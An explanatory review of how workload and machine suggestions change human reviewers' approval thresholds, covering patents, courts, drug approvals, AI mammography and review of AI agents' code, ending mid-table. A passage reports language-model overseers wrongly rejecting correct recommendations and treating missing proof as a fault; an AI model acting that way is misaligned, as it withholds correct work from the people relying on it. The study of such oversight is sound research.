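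Examiners earn credits for their first written decision on an application and for its final outcome, whether they grant a patent or the applicant gives up. The Office expects a certain number of credits every two weeks, which determines the hours per application. Examiners in higher pay grades get fewer hours. For an application about artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade 7 gets 45 hours and one at grade 14 gets 23. Each promotion between those grades cuts the time by 10 to 15%.

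### A promotion that costs time

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed nearly 9,000 examiners through these promotions, analysing over a million applications that the examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within small groups of examiners who cover the same technology, so a promoted examiner shouldn't start receiving better ones.

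The same examiners granted a larger share of applications after each promotion. By grade 14, their grant rate was 19 percentage points higher than at grade 7, or 10 points higher after adjusting for years of experience. The average grant rate across all grades was 68%.

Examiners also seem to have searched less. An invention can be new and still be too obvious to patent. To reject it as obvious, an examiner usually has to find several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Obviousness made up 45% of rejections on average, and this share fell by about 5 percentage points between grades 7 and 14. Among the earlier documents cited in granted patents, the share added by examiners also fell, by 2 to 5 points. This is a crude measure of searching, because it covers only granted patents and depends on how many documents the applicant supplies.

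To judge whether the additional patents were worse, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 US patents whose applicants had also applied in Europe and Japan. Those patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by examiners at grade 14 were 7 percentage points less likely to be approved by both offices than those granted at grade 7.

The additional patents may have been weaker than that average suggests. Suppose an examiner who granted 55 of every 100 applications now grants 70, and the share of those patents that also succeed abroad falls from 50% to 43%. The number succeeding abroad rises only from about 28 to 30, so just two or three of the 15 additional patents succeed there.

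Less supervision might also explain the higher grant rate, because examiners gain the right to sign their own decisions at the last two promotions. But grant rates rose at earlier promotions too, and the clearest fall was in the most time-consuming kind of rejection. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge, however, that supervisors may informally check promoted examiners less closely even at lower grades. Higher pay is a less likely explanation, because examiners' pay kept rising while they stayed at one grade, but their grant rate eventually fell, by over 5 percentage points at grade 14. Perhaps they learned to review cases in less time.

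### Why haste leads to yes

US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't state a reason to reject it has to grant it. A grant also needs almost no written justification. A rejection takes longer to write, and the examiner has more work to do if the applicant disputes it or amends the application. An examiner short of time could write a vague rejection, but even that takes longer than a grant and invites a reply.

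Examiners can therefore grant more bad patents without consciously lowering their standards. Suppose that half of all applications are good, and that a full search turns up a reason to reject 80% of the bad ones and, by mistake, 10% of the good ones. If each half of the search is equally productive, an examiner who stops halfway finds a reason to reject only 55% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. (Each half misses 45% of the bad ones, and 45% × 45% is about 20%.)

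The first two rows of the table show the results. In the last two rows, the reviewer rejects a candidate unless they find a reason to accept. A full search finds one for 80% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones.

| If the reviewer finds nothing | Search | Good accepted | Bad accepted | d' | c | Approval rate | False share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | Full | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | −0.2 | 55% | 18% |
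| Accept | Half | 95% | 45% | 1.8 | −0.8 | 70% | 32% |
| Reject | Full | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 45% | 11% |
| Reject | Half | 55% | 5% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 30% | 8% |

Haste reduces the reviewer's skill equally whether the default is yes or no, but it moves the measured threshold in opposite directions. When the default is yes, about five in six of the additional acceptances are bad. When the default is no, the hurried reviewer misses 45% of the good candidates instead of 20%, but a smaller share of the accepted candidates are bad, so a principal who checks only those might conclude that haste had improved the decisions.

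The patent results fit the first two rows, but they can't confirm the values of d' and c because the foreign decisions measure quality only for patents that the US office granted. Examiners searched less and made fewer obviousness rejections, which suggests that they found less evidence against applications. This points to a loss of skill as well as a looser threshold.

### Would more time be worth it?

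Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, studied drug patents, focusing on secondary patents, which cover features other than the active ingredient, such as how patients take the drug. These patents can delay cheaper generic versions. After a promotion, the chance that an examiner's secondary patents were valid dropped by about 10 percentage points, then recovered within a year.

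Patents on active ingredients showed no such drop. A chemical structure is fairly easy to search for, so examiners probably need less time to find earlier work. This supports the idea that haste does the most damage where faults take longest to find. Examiners' time per application also changed for a reason other than promotion in 2010, when the Patent Office gave all of them two more hours. The measured validity of secondary drug patents then rose.

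Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving patent examiners 50% more time would reduce the share of invalid secondary patents by 10 percentage points. If examiners had this extra time for one year's applications, generic drugs would arrive a combined 18.5 years earlier, or about one year for each of 19 products. They estimate that the gains from lower prices and fewer lawsuits would far exceed the cost of the extra time.

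In 2001, the legal scholar Mark Lemley argued against giving examiners more time for every application. Few patents ever lead to a lawsuit or a licence, so he thought it better to let courts examine those few closely. This is the earlier argument that a good second check justifies a lenient first one. Frakes and Wasserman replied in their 2017 paper with a rough calculation for all technologies. They estimated that giving every examiner as much time per application as a grade 7 examiner gets would save more in litigation than it added to the payroll, and that the Office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

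Lemley's argument is weakest for drugs, because a generic manufacturer must either wait for the patent to expire or challenge it in court. An invalid patent can keep prices high until someone wins in court. But unless the Office hires more examiners, longer reviews would mean fewer decisions and a longer wait for everyone, including applicants with good inventions.

### Judges with too many appeals

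Appeals judges also have an easier option, since affirming a trial court's ruling often takes less research and a shorter written opinion than reversing it. If judges short of time favour the easier option, overloaded courts should reverse fewer rulings.

*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) tested this using a surge in appeals. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government sped up deportation cases, and tens of thousands of immigrants appealed. Most of the appeals went to two regional federal appeals courts, one based in New York and the other covering the western states. Those courts' caseloads grew by more than 40%. Huang studied civil cases, such as contract and copyright disputes, which had nothing to do with the deportation cases but competed for the same judges' time. The study left out the immigration appeals because their quality could have changed during the rush.

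Three years into the surge, the share of civil appeals that ended in at least a partial reversal had fallen by about 4 percentage points in both courts, from earlier averages of about 10% in New York and 13% in the West. That was a drop of roughly a third. The rate stayed fairly steady in the other regions.

An earlier shortage of judges in New York provides a second test. By early 1998, five of the court's 13 seats were empty. Reversals fell sharply as the vacancies built up and rebounded after the Senate filled four of the seats later that year. A change in the judges' politics can't easily explain this, because both the departures and the new appointments increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents. The number of civil appeals also didn't change suddenly in either period.

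This is good evidence that workload changed the verdicts, though it rests mainly on two courts. It doesn't show whether the verdicts got worse, because Huang had no independent measure of which rulings deserved reversal. Judges may have required clearer mistakes before reversing, which would be a change in threshold, or they and their staff may have read less closely and noticed fewer mistakes. Huang reports that Jon Newman, a former chief judge of the New York court, thought a conscious change unlikely.

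Huang also suggests that an overloaded court may be right to defer more to the trial judge. Signal detection theory supports this. Suppose 90% of rulings are sound and the two kinds of error are equally bad. If affirming counts as "yes", the best value of c is −1.5 for a court with a d' of 1.5, but −2.2 if overload cuts d' to 1.0. Judges who can no longer examine a case well should rely more on the fact that most rulings are sound. Even then, the loss of skill leads to more errors overall.

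A heavy caseload may also make judges better at immigration cases while leaving them less time for civil ones. *Judicial Specialization and Deference in Asylum Cases* argues that judges who repeatedly review one agency's decisions learn enough to scrutinise them more closely.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

A 1992 law set the first binding deadlines for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs. The law also made drug companies pay fees, which funded more reviewers. The FDA had to review nine out of ten applications on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars. With more reviewers, each didn't necessarily have fewer hours per drug, but they could no longer take an extra month without risking a penalty.

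Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals then bunched before the deadlines. For urgent drugs with a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. The likelihood fell to about a twelfth of its peak by the eighth month. Approvals had shown no such peak before the law.

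Approvals would bunch before deadlines even if the FDA finished careful reviews just in time, so the drugs' later safety records are better evidence of whether it accepted weaker evidence. In a sample of 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the label, and 6.9 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons.

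The FDA had disputed an earlier version of this finding. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had one of these two problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

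Those percentages correspond to only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few missing warnings make a large difference. The two sides also seem to have counted deadline approvals differently. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, but Carpenter's revised data put only 28% in that group. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study also contained errors and ignored other obvious explanations for the safety problems. The link between deadlines and safety is therefore much less certain than the link between deadlines and approval timing.

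Even if the link is real, we can't tell whether thresholds fell. The data cover only approved drugs, so they leave out good drugs that the FDA turned down. The FDA also decides on doses and label warnings, and a hurried reviewer might approve a useful drug with inadequate instructions, so a later warning doesn't mean that approval was a mistake. Carpenter and colleagues found some evidence from advisory committees that deadlines cut short the discussion of doses and labels, which comes late.

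Approval may not be the easier verdict for the FDA. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a rejection before the deadline often sends the work back to the company, with less risk to the agency's reputation. If effort were all that mattered, we might expect rushed reviewers to reject more often.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, suggest that regulators might favour approval because the public and the industry can count approvals at once, while side effects may take years to appear. Cohen and colleagues found that regulators in the US, Europe and East Asia issued 19% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the US and before Lunar New Year in East Asia. Formal deadlines can't easily explain this pattern, because they run from the date of each application.

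In the US and Europe, where data on side effects were available, drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported harm. Drugs approved in December had even more in years when regulators had approved few drugs earlier in the year. Regulators seem to have been trying to meet an output target they set for themselves, like police officers catching up at the end of the month, more than responding to ordinary workload pressure. But Cohen and colleagues didn't know when drugs were rejected, so they couldn't check whether rejections also rose in December. They also had no measure of the drugs' benefits. If regulators normally demand too much evidence, a looser threshold could help patients overall, even with more side effects.

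### When no is the easier answer

Workload can also make reviewers stricter. Huang quotes the appeals judge Richard Posner, who believed that busy trial judges had quietly made it easier to dismiss lawsuits or decide them without a trial. In his view, these judges had come to require more evidence before letting a lawsuit go to trial. Rejecting a lawsuit early avoids a trial, just as granting a patent spares an examiner from writing a rejection. Posner was giving his impression as a judge rather than reporting a measurement.

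Prescribing software may warn a doctor that a new drug could react badly with one the patient already takes. The candidate here is the proposed change to the prescription. To accept it, the doctor may have to check the patient's records and choose another drug, while dismissing the alert leaves the original order in place. Clinicians dismiss most of these alerts. When they don't have time to investigate them all, the easier option is to dismiss them, and they can miss warnings that should have changed the treatment.

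However, a high dismissal rate doesn't prove that clinicians are too strict. If only one alert in ten is warranted, the careful reviewer from the earlier examples would dismiss about 84% of all alerts, including 40% of the warranted ones. Clinicians who learn that most alerts are false have good reason to become stricter even when they aren't busy, as people do in laboratory searches for rare targets. To separate the effects of haste and rarity, researchers would have to check patients' records for both accepted and dismissed alerts, and compare busy shifts with quiet ones that had the same share of warranted alerts.

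## Does a machine's suggestion itself make people readier to say yes?

Machine-made candidates reach reviewers with a suggestion to accept them, because a machine has already picked them out. Patent examiners usually don't get such a suggestion. It could lower a reviewer's threshold even if the workload stays the same. To test this, researchers have to vary the suggestion while keeping the number of cases and the time for each constant.

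In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) had 376 volunteers judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The volunteers worked on paper, without a time limit. Some saw only the photographs, while others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly recorded the decision of a computer or another human. The labels carried no information, because for each pair half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other.

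| Label | Same-person pairs judged "same" | Different-person pairs judged "same" | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels moved the decision threshold, c, which was clearly lower with "same person" than with "different people", while the differences in d' were within the margin of error. The comparison with no label is less certain because the margins of error for c overlap. The labels had nearly the same effect whether volunteers thought they came from a computer or a person, so this wasn't deference to machines in particular.

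The volunteers couldn't know that the labels were useless, and giving a second opinion some weight is often sensible. The weight it deserves depends on how often it is right.

### A separate threshold for flagged candidates

Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model, proposed in 1985, has become the usual account of how people use yes-or-no advice from a machine, according to *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017). In this model, the reviewer applies a looser cut-off to candidates the machine has flagged as good than to the rest.

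Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give formulas for the best pair of thresholds. If R is the optimal likelihood ratio for a reviewer working alone, then

optimal ratio if flagged = R × (machine's false-positive rate)/(machine's detection rate)

optimal ratio if not flagged = R × (1 − machine's false-positive rate)/(1 − machine's detection rate)

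In the poor pool, 100 of the 1,000 candidates are good. If the two errors do equal harm, a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 who works alone should use a ratio of 9, which puts the cut-off at 2.21. If a machine then flags 80% of the good candidates and 20% of the bad ones, the best ratio falls to 9 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.25 for flagged candidates and rises to 9 × 0.8/0.2 = 36 for the others.

| Reviewer | Cut-off if flagged | Cut-off if not flagged | Good accepted | Bad accepted | False share | Total errors |
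| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No machine | 2.21 | 2.21 | 24 | 12 | 34% | 88 |
| Best use of the machine | 1.29 | 3.14 | 48 | 18 | 28% | 70 |
| Moves half as far as is best | 1.75 | 2.68 | 34 | 10 | 22% | 76 |
| Trusts the machine too much | 0.25 | 4.18 | 72 | 72 | 50% | 100 |
| Accepts whatever it flags | none | none accepted | 80 | 180 | 69% | 200 |

A reviewer who makes the best use of the machine accepts flagged candidates on much weaker evidence than before, yet finds twice as many good candidates, and a smaller share of the candidates they accept are false. So a lower threshold for flagged candidates isn't a fault in itself.

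Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than its accuracy justifies. The reviewer in the fourth row believes the machine flags 95% of good candidates and only 5% of bad ones, sets both cut-offs accordingly, and makes more errors than a reviewer with no machine. The last row shows the extreme case of this bias.

The two optimal ratios differ by a factor of 16 here. Meyer and Kuchar point out that this factor depends only on the machine's accuracy, not on the reviewer's skill or the harm errors do. If a machine recommends every candidate, its detection rate and false-positive rate are both 100%, so the reviewer shouldn't lower the threshold at all. The same applies to a coding agent that submits every change with a confident summary of its merits.

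The formulas also assume that the machine and the reviewer make mistakes independently. If the same bad candidates tend to fool both, a flag is weaker evidence, and the reviewer should shift their threshold less in response.

### Too little trust in good machines

People often shift their threshold too little in response to a machine's suggestion. Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments with 113 people, who judged whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. An automated aid suggested an answer, and participants were told, truthfully, that it was right 93% of the time. They were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, so they would have done better to copy its answer every time. Their threshold, c, was about 1.3 lower when the aid suggested orange (the "yes") than when it suggested blue, roughly half the ideal difference. Neither feedback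 after every answer nor a points system fixed this.

The shift doesn't prove that people kept two thresholds. Bartlett and McCarley note that c would change in the same direction under any strategy that makes people tend to agree with the aid, such as copying its answer on some trials and ignoring it on others. A study of real reviewers would have the same problem, because someone who approves a third of the flagged candidates unread and judges the rest carefully could look like someone who reads everything with a looser threshold.

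Other experiments have found similar underuse. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues) reanalysed five experiments in which people compared faces with help from a recognition system. The people with this help consistently did worse than the system alone. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) found that people combined their judgement with a machine's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. In two experiments reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), people who were bad at the task relied too little on a system that was much better at it.

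People who are much less skilled than the machine have little to add, even if they use it perfectly. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that a person with a d' of 1 and a machine with a d' of 2 can reach a combined d' of about 2.06 at best. The gain is larger when they are equally skilled. A person and a machine that each have a d' of 1 can reach about 1.3.

People make the opposite mistake with poor machines and rely on them too much. In experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants decided whether to run a simulated production process, with a red or green light as advice. They kept responding to the light even when it was unrelated to the state of the system. Automation bias is therefore a greater danger with poor machines than with good ones, at least in these simple tasks.

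Frequent false alarms can also make people distrust a machine, as with the clinicians who dismiss most prescription alerts. Some of this distrust is justified. Suppose the principal wants more proposals and resets the machine in our example to flag 95% of the good candidates and 50% of the bad ones. The machine distinguishes good from bad about as well as before, but it now flags 545 candidates instead of 260, and a flagged candidate is less likely to be good. The best cut-off for flagged candidates therefore rises from 1.29 to 1.79. If the reviewer stays at 1.29, 44% of the flagged candidates they accept will be bad, compared with 31% at the new best cut-off. A principal who makes a machine flag more candidates therefore needs reviewers to be stricter with its suggestions, but may well be asking them for more approvals at the same time.

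### Older computer marks on mammograms

The most evidence from professional work comes from breast screening. The candidate is a possible cancer, and accepting it means recalling the woman for further tests. From the late 1990s, radiologists could use computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious spots on the X-ray.

In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers recalled 7% of normal cases that had a computer mark and 2% of those without one. For cancers, the figures were 58% and 7%. Marks appeared on 64% of the normal cases and 65% of the cancers, so the presence of a mark barely helped to tell them apart. The mark's position did matter, since readers recalled 82% of cancer cases when the computer had marked the relevant area and 15% when it hadn't.

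We can't conclude that the marks caused all of these differences, because the computer probably marked normal tissue that already looked suspicious to people and missed cancers that are hard for anyone to see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* provides better evidence. In this laboratory experiment, people raised more false alarms when the computer marked the wrong place than when it marked nothing. They raised fewer false alarms overall when they called up the marks themselves than when the marks appeared automatically.

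Some older studies found that computer marks led to more recalls of healthy women, but one by Stephen Taplin and colleagues did not. According to Patient Care Online, the software in that study slightly improved doctors' ability to recognise that a woman did not have cancer.

### A randomised trial of AI-supported screening

More recent AI systems have produced better results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

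*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the interim figures for the first 80,033 women, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* adds the yield of the recalls. The last row of the table comes from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and covers all 105,934 women in the trial except 19 whom the researchers excluded. Interval cancers are found between scheduled screenings, so they include cancers the radiologists missed.

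| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women recalled | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Recalls that found cancer (yield) | 28.3% | 24.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The interim difference in cancers found narrowly missed statistical significance, but later results were clearer. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers without more false positives and cut radiologists' reading by 44%. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, standard reading detected 73.8% of cancers, significantly fewer than AI-supported reading, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

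These figures imply that AI-supported reading detected about 80% of cancers. If radiologists had reached that rate only by lowering their threshold, we would expect the false-positive rate to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, or ten more healthy women recalled per 1,000. The false-positive rate didn't rise, so the screening process as a whole must have become better at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

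The trial can't isolate the effect of a suggestion on an individual radiologist, because the AI system also changed how many people read each image. Radiologists may have become more lenient with marked areas and stricter with unmarked ones, as they should under the contingent criterion model. They also had less to read. A hospital that used the same system to make each radiologist read twice as many mammograms might get different results.

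National programmes have reported similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark introduced AI-supported reading, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 compared with 38.3. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the women, the radiologists or the equipment may also have differed.

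*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research published up to 2025, found that only one randomised trial, which tested one AI system in one country, had shown an increase in cancer detection. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a much larger trial has now begun and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

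### Why bigger databases return closer lookalikes

When police search a database for a face or a fingerprint, the machine returns the closest matches, whether or not the right person is among them. The more people the database holds, the more closely the best wrong match will resemble the person police are looking for.

Suppose a search program scores each stored record's similarity to the one from the crime scene, and the scores of unrelated people form a bell curve. In a database of 10,000 people, the closest unrelated person will typically score about 3.7 standard deviations above average. In a database of 100 million, that rises to about 5.6. A culprit whose record scored 5 standard deviations above average would easily stand out in the small database, but about 29 unrelated people would score higher in the large one. Real scores may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, but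 more records will still produce closer lookalikes.

This makes the examiner's task harder without changing the examiner. On the two curves, the search moves the bad candidates to the right, towards the good ones. If it moves them by 0.75 standard deviations, the careful reviewer's d' drops from 1.5 to 0.75, and with the same cut-off, the false-positive rate rises from 10.6% to 31%. Howard and colleagues warn that people and algorithms may rate the same faces as similar, which would make some of the machine's mistakes hard for examiners to spot.

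A long list of candidates adds to the risk. If an examiner has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting any one lookalike, and judges each separately, the chance of at least one wrong match is 34% for a list of eight and 64% for a list of 20.

Howard and colleagues describe an experiment by White and colleagues in which people compared a face with eight candidates that an algorithm had selected for their similarity. The participants answered correctly less than 70% of the time, and many of their errors were false matches with people of the same demographic group. This shows that such lists are hard, but it doesn't show whether knowing that an algorithm chose the faces also lowered people's thresholds. The experiment with labels, which also used pairs that an algorithm had rated as hard to tell apart, is better evidence on that point.

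### Haste, difficulty and the reviewer's own skill

Langer and colleagues use signal detection theory to analyse what makes human oversight of AI effective. They group the factors that influence an overseer's sensitivity and threshold by whether they come from the task, the system or the person. They also extend the theory from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, which requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first. The same overseer's sensitivity (d') could be high by one standard and low by another.

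The experiments above include examples of all three influences: the accuracy of the aid (system), people's own ability (person) and difficulty (task). In the study by Douer and Meyer, people's ability affected how well they used the aid. When the task was hard, people in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* were more likely to seek an aid's help and were more influenced by it, which hurt them when the aid was unreliable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds organisational influences, including how much time overseers have and who is responsible for what, and volume pressure acts mainly through these.

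*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* separated the effect of time pressure from that of an automated aid. The aid was right 85% of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms. It made participants readier to report a target, while time pressure made them less ready to do so, and neither effect changed the size of the other. Reporting a target in baggage screening means rejecting the bag, so the aid made people stricter with bags and time pressure made them more lenient. If an aid and a faster pace were introduced together, c might change little even though both had affected people's decisions.

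The time pressure in that experiment was fairly mild, and people were more accurate without the aid, so they had good reason not to rely on it. In earlier experiments with much tighter limits, a highly reliable aid could reduce the harm from haste, perhaps because people had no choice but to follow it. A reviewer with only seconds per candidate may therefore rely on a machine far more than the participants under mild pressure did. These experiments were also too short to show whether reliance grows over months of use, as the rising approval of AI-written code might suggest.

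### When the overseer is a language model

Principals who run out of human reviewers may give the job to another AI system, which may respond differently to the same information. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues tested five language models as overseers. On average, the models became stricter when they read longer accounts of an assistant's checks, but no people judged the same tasks for comparison.

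The size of the effect varied greatly. The tasks involved choosing a restaurant that met several criteria, based on customer reviews. When the reviews weren't labeled by restaurant, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of correct recommendations that came with no account and 96% of those with the most elaborate one. For two Anthropic models, the rejection rate was only 8 to 11 percentage points higher with the most elaborate account than with none.

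The stated reason for about 60% of the wrong rejections in this condition was that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Adding the labels eliminated that complaint and made wrong rejections much less common. But three of the five models still rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts became more elaborate. In some of these rejections, the models treated a lack of positive proof as evidence of a fault.

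The models caught nearly all of the planted errors, however long the account. But they could always see the review that exposed each error, so Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether an elaborate account would help hide a subtler error. Chen and colleagues had also considered that a long account might persuade an overseer that the checking was already done, which could still be true of people.

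## Do reviewers of AI-written code and papers lower the bar as volume grows?

Yu and colleagues studied real code reviews on GitHub, a website where developers store code and review one another's changes. From a public dataset of changes that coding agents proposed in 2025, they selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

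The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and it rose by more between the first and last tenth of their experience.

| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviews that only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
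| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The median time between a proposal and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload, with reviewers looking less closely and approving proposals by reflex after many uneventful approvals.

### How much did reviewers change?

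The 14.5-point rise in the table may reflect the busiest reviewers more than a typical one. The 52 people who wrote 50 or more reviews each accounted for at least 23% of the total. When each reviewer is weighted equally, the average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the earlier half to 36.6% in the later half.

Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change. These shares are noisy because the median reviewer wrote 17 reviews. Each half of that reviewer's record contains eight or nine, so one more approval raises the rate by about 12 points. Some people who seemed to get stricter may just have had a run of bad changes to review. Most of those whose rate stayed the same had never approved anything (52 people) or had approved everything (5 people). The rise across the whole group is too consistent to be chance, but we can't say which individuals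 changed.

The approval rate also depends on how often reviewers give a verdict, not only on how readily they accept. GitHub lets reviewers comment without giving a verdict, and most of these reviews did only that. About nine of the 14.5 points came from a fall in comment-only reviews, so the rise may be partly because reviewers became more willing to give a verdict.

### Did they look less closely?

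Yu and colleagues use comments to measure reviewers' effort. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those whose rate stayed stable wrote slightly more. In their view, reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected just as closely.

However, comments mostly record what a reviewer found wrong or unclear. If the changes got better, we would expect more approvals and fewer comments even from reviewers who still read every line. The longer wait doesn't show how carefully reviewers read, because it includes the time a change spent in the queue before anyone opened it.

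The comparison with human-written code is more informative. In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved agents' changes less often than people's (30.7% of reviews compared with 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' changes was about ten points higher. Reviewers therefore hadn't become more lenient towards everyone. But developers may have begun to give agents the straightforward jobs and keep the contentious ones, which would raise agents' approval rate and lower people's without any change in standards. The typical agent change didn't get smaller over the period, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty.

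Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of reviewers' experience from the effect of the date. If better agents explained the rise in approval, approval should follow the date, since everyone gets an update at about the same time. In their statistical models, the number of reviews a person had already done predicted approval, and the date hardly did. This is weak evidence for habituation, because a person's review count rises with the date and 17 reviews give a model little data to separate the two effects.

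People who reviewed several agents became more approving of three of them by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. The makers of all of them released updates that year, so improvements in the agents may explain the similar rises. Among all 400 reviewers, the rise was statistically clear only for GitHub's Copilot.

### What later defects could tell us

Better code and weaker review would have opposite effects on the false share, as in the first section's example. Suppose these reviewers had the skill and cut-off of the careful reviewer from the earlier examples, and about 40% of changes were good. They would approve 30.1% of changes, and 21% of the approved changes would be bad. Approval could rise to 36.8% in several ways. If the share of good changes rose to 53%, the false share would fall to 13%. If reviewers instead lowered their cut-off by a quarter of a standard deviation, it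 would rise to 26%. If they approved one change in ten unread and judged the others as before, it would rise to 31%.

| Explanation | Defects among approved changes | Approval when the queue is short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earned trust in improving code | Become rarer | Stays high |
| Habituation | Become more common with experience | Stays high |
| Backlog | Become more common in busy weeks | Falls back |

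To use this table, researchers would need to know which approved changes later proved faulty, how many reviews the approver had already done, and how many changes were waiting for review at the time. They would also have to give every change the same amount of time for faults to appear, or recent approvals would look better than they are.

Trust may also be earned if reviewers started out too suspicious and then learned that the agents were better than they had assumed. They would be right to lower their cut-off, but the false share would still rise, so no one could recognise this case from defects alone. Someone would also have to check a sample of rejected changes and decide how bad it is to lose a good one.

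In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged changes (those accepted into a project's code) from the same dataset and roughly the same months. They checked whether a later change fixed a fault in each one within 30 days. Two people labelled a sample of possible fixes and a language model labelled the rest. A further check found that 90% of the fixes the model identified were genuine. About 3.7% of the agents' merged changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of those by people. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes.

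By mid-2025, reviewers were approving agents' changes more often than people's, although the agents' changes were more likely to need repair. This doesn't fit well with the idea that reviewers had correctly learned that agents write better code, though agents' code could have been improving while still being worse than people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared two groups of changes and didn't track reviewers over time. They also cite an estimate that 61% of agents' changes had no recorded human review, so some of the faulty ones may have had no human reviewer at all, rather than one who had lowered their standards.

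The harm may also be smaller than the odds suggest. In about 70% of cases, the agent that wrote the faulty change also wrote the fix. A project may therefore have good reason to merge a rough version and let the agent repair it later, if someone notices the fault.

### A company that asked for twice as many changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without a spending limit. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

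The company had roughly reached its target by April 2026. The median change nearly doubled in size, so developers weren't reaching the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of changes with | Before | April 2026 |
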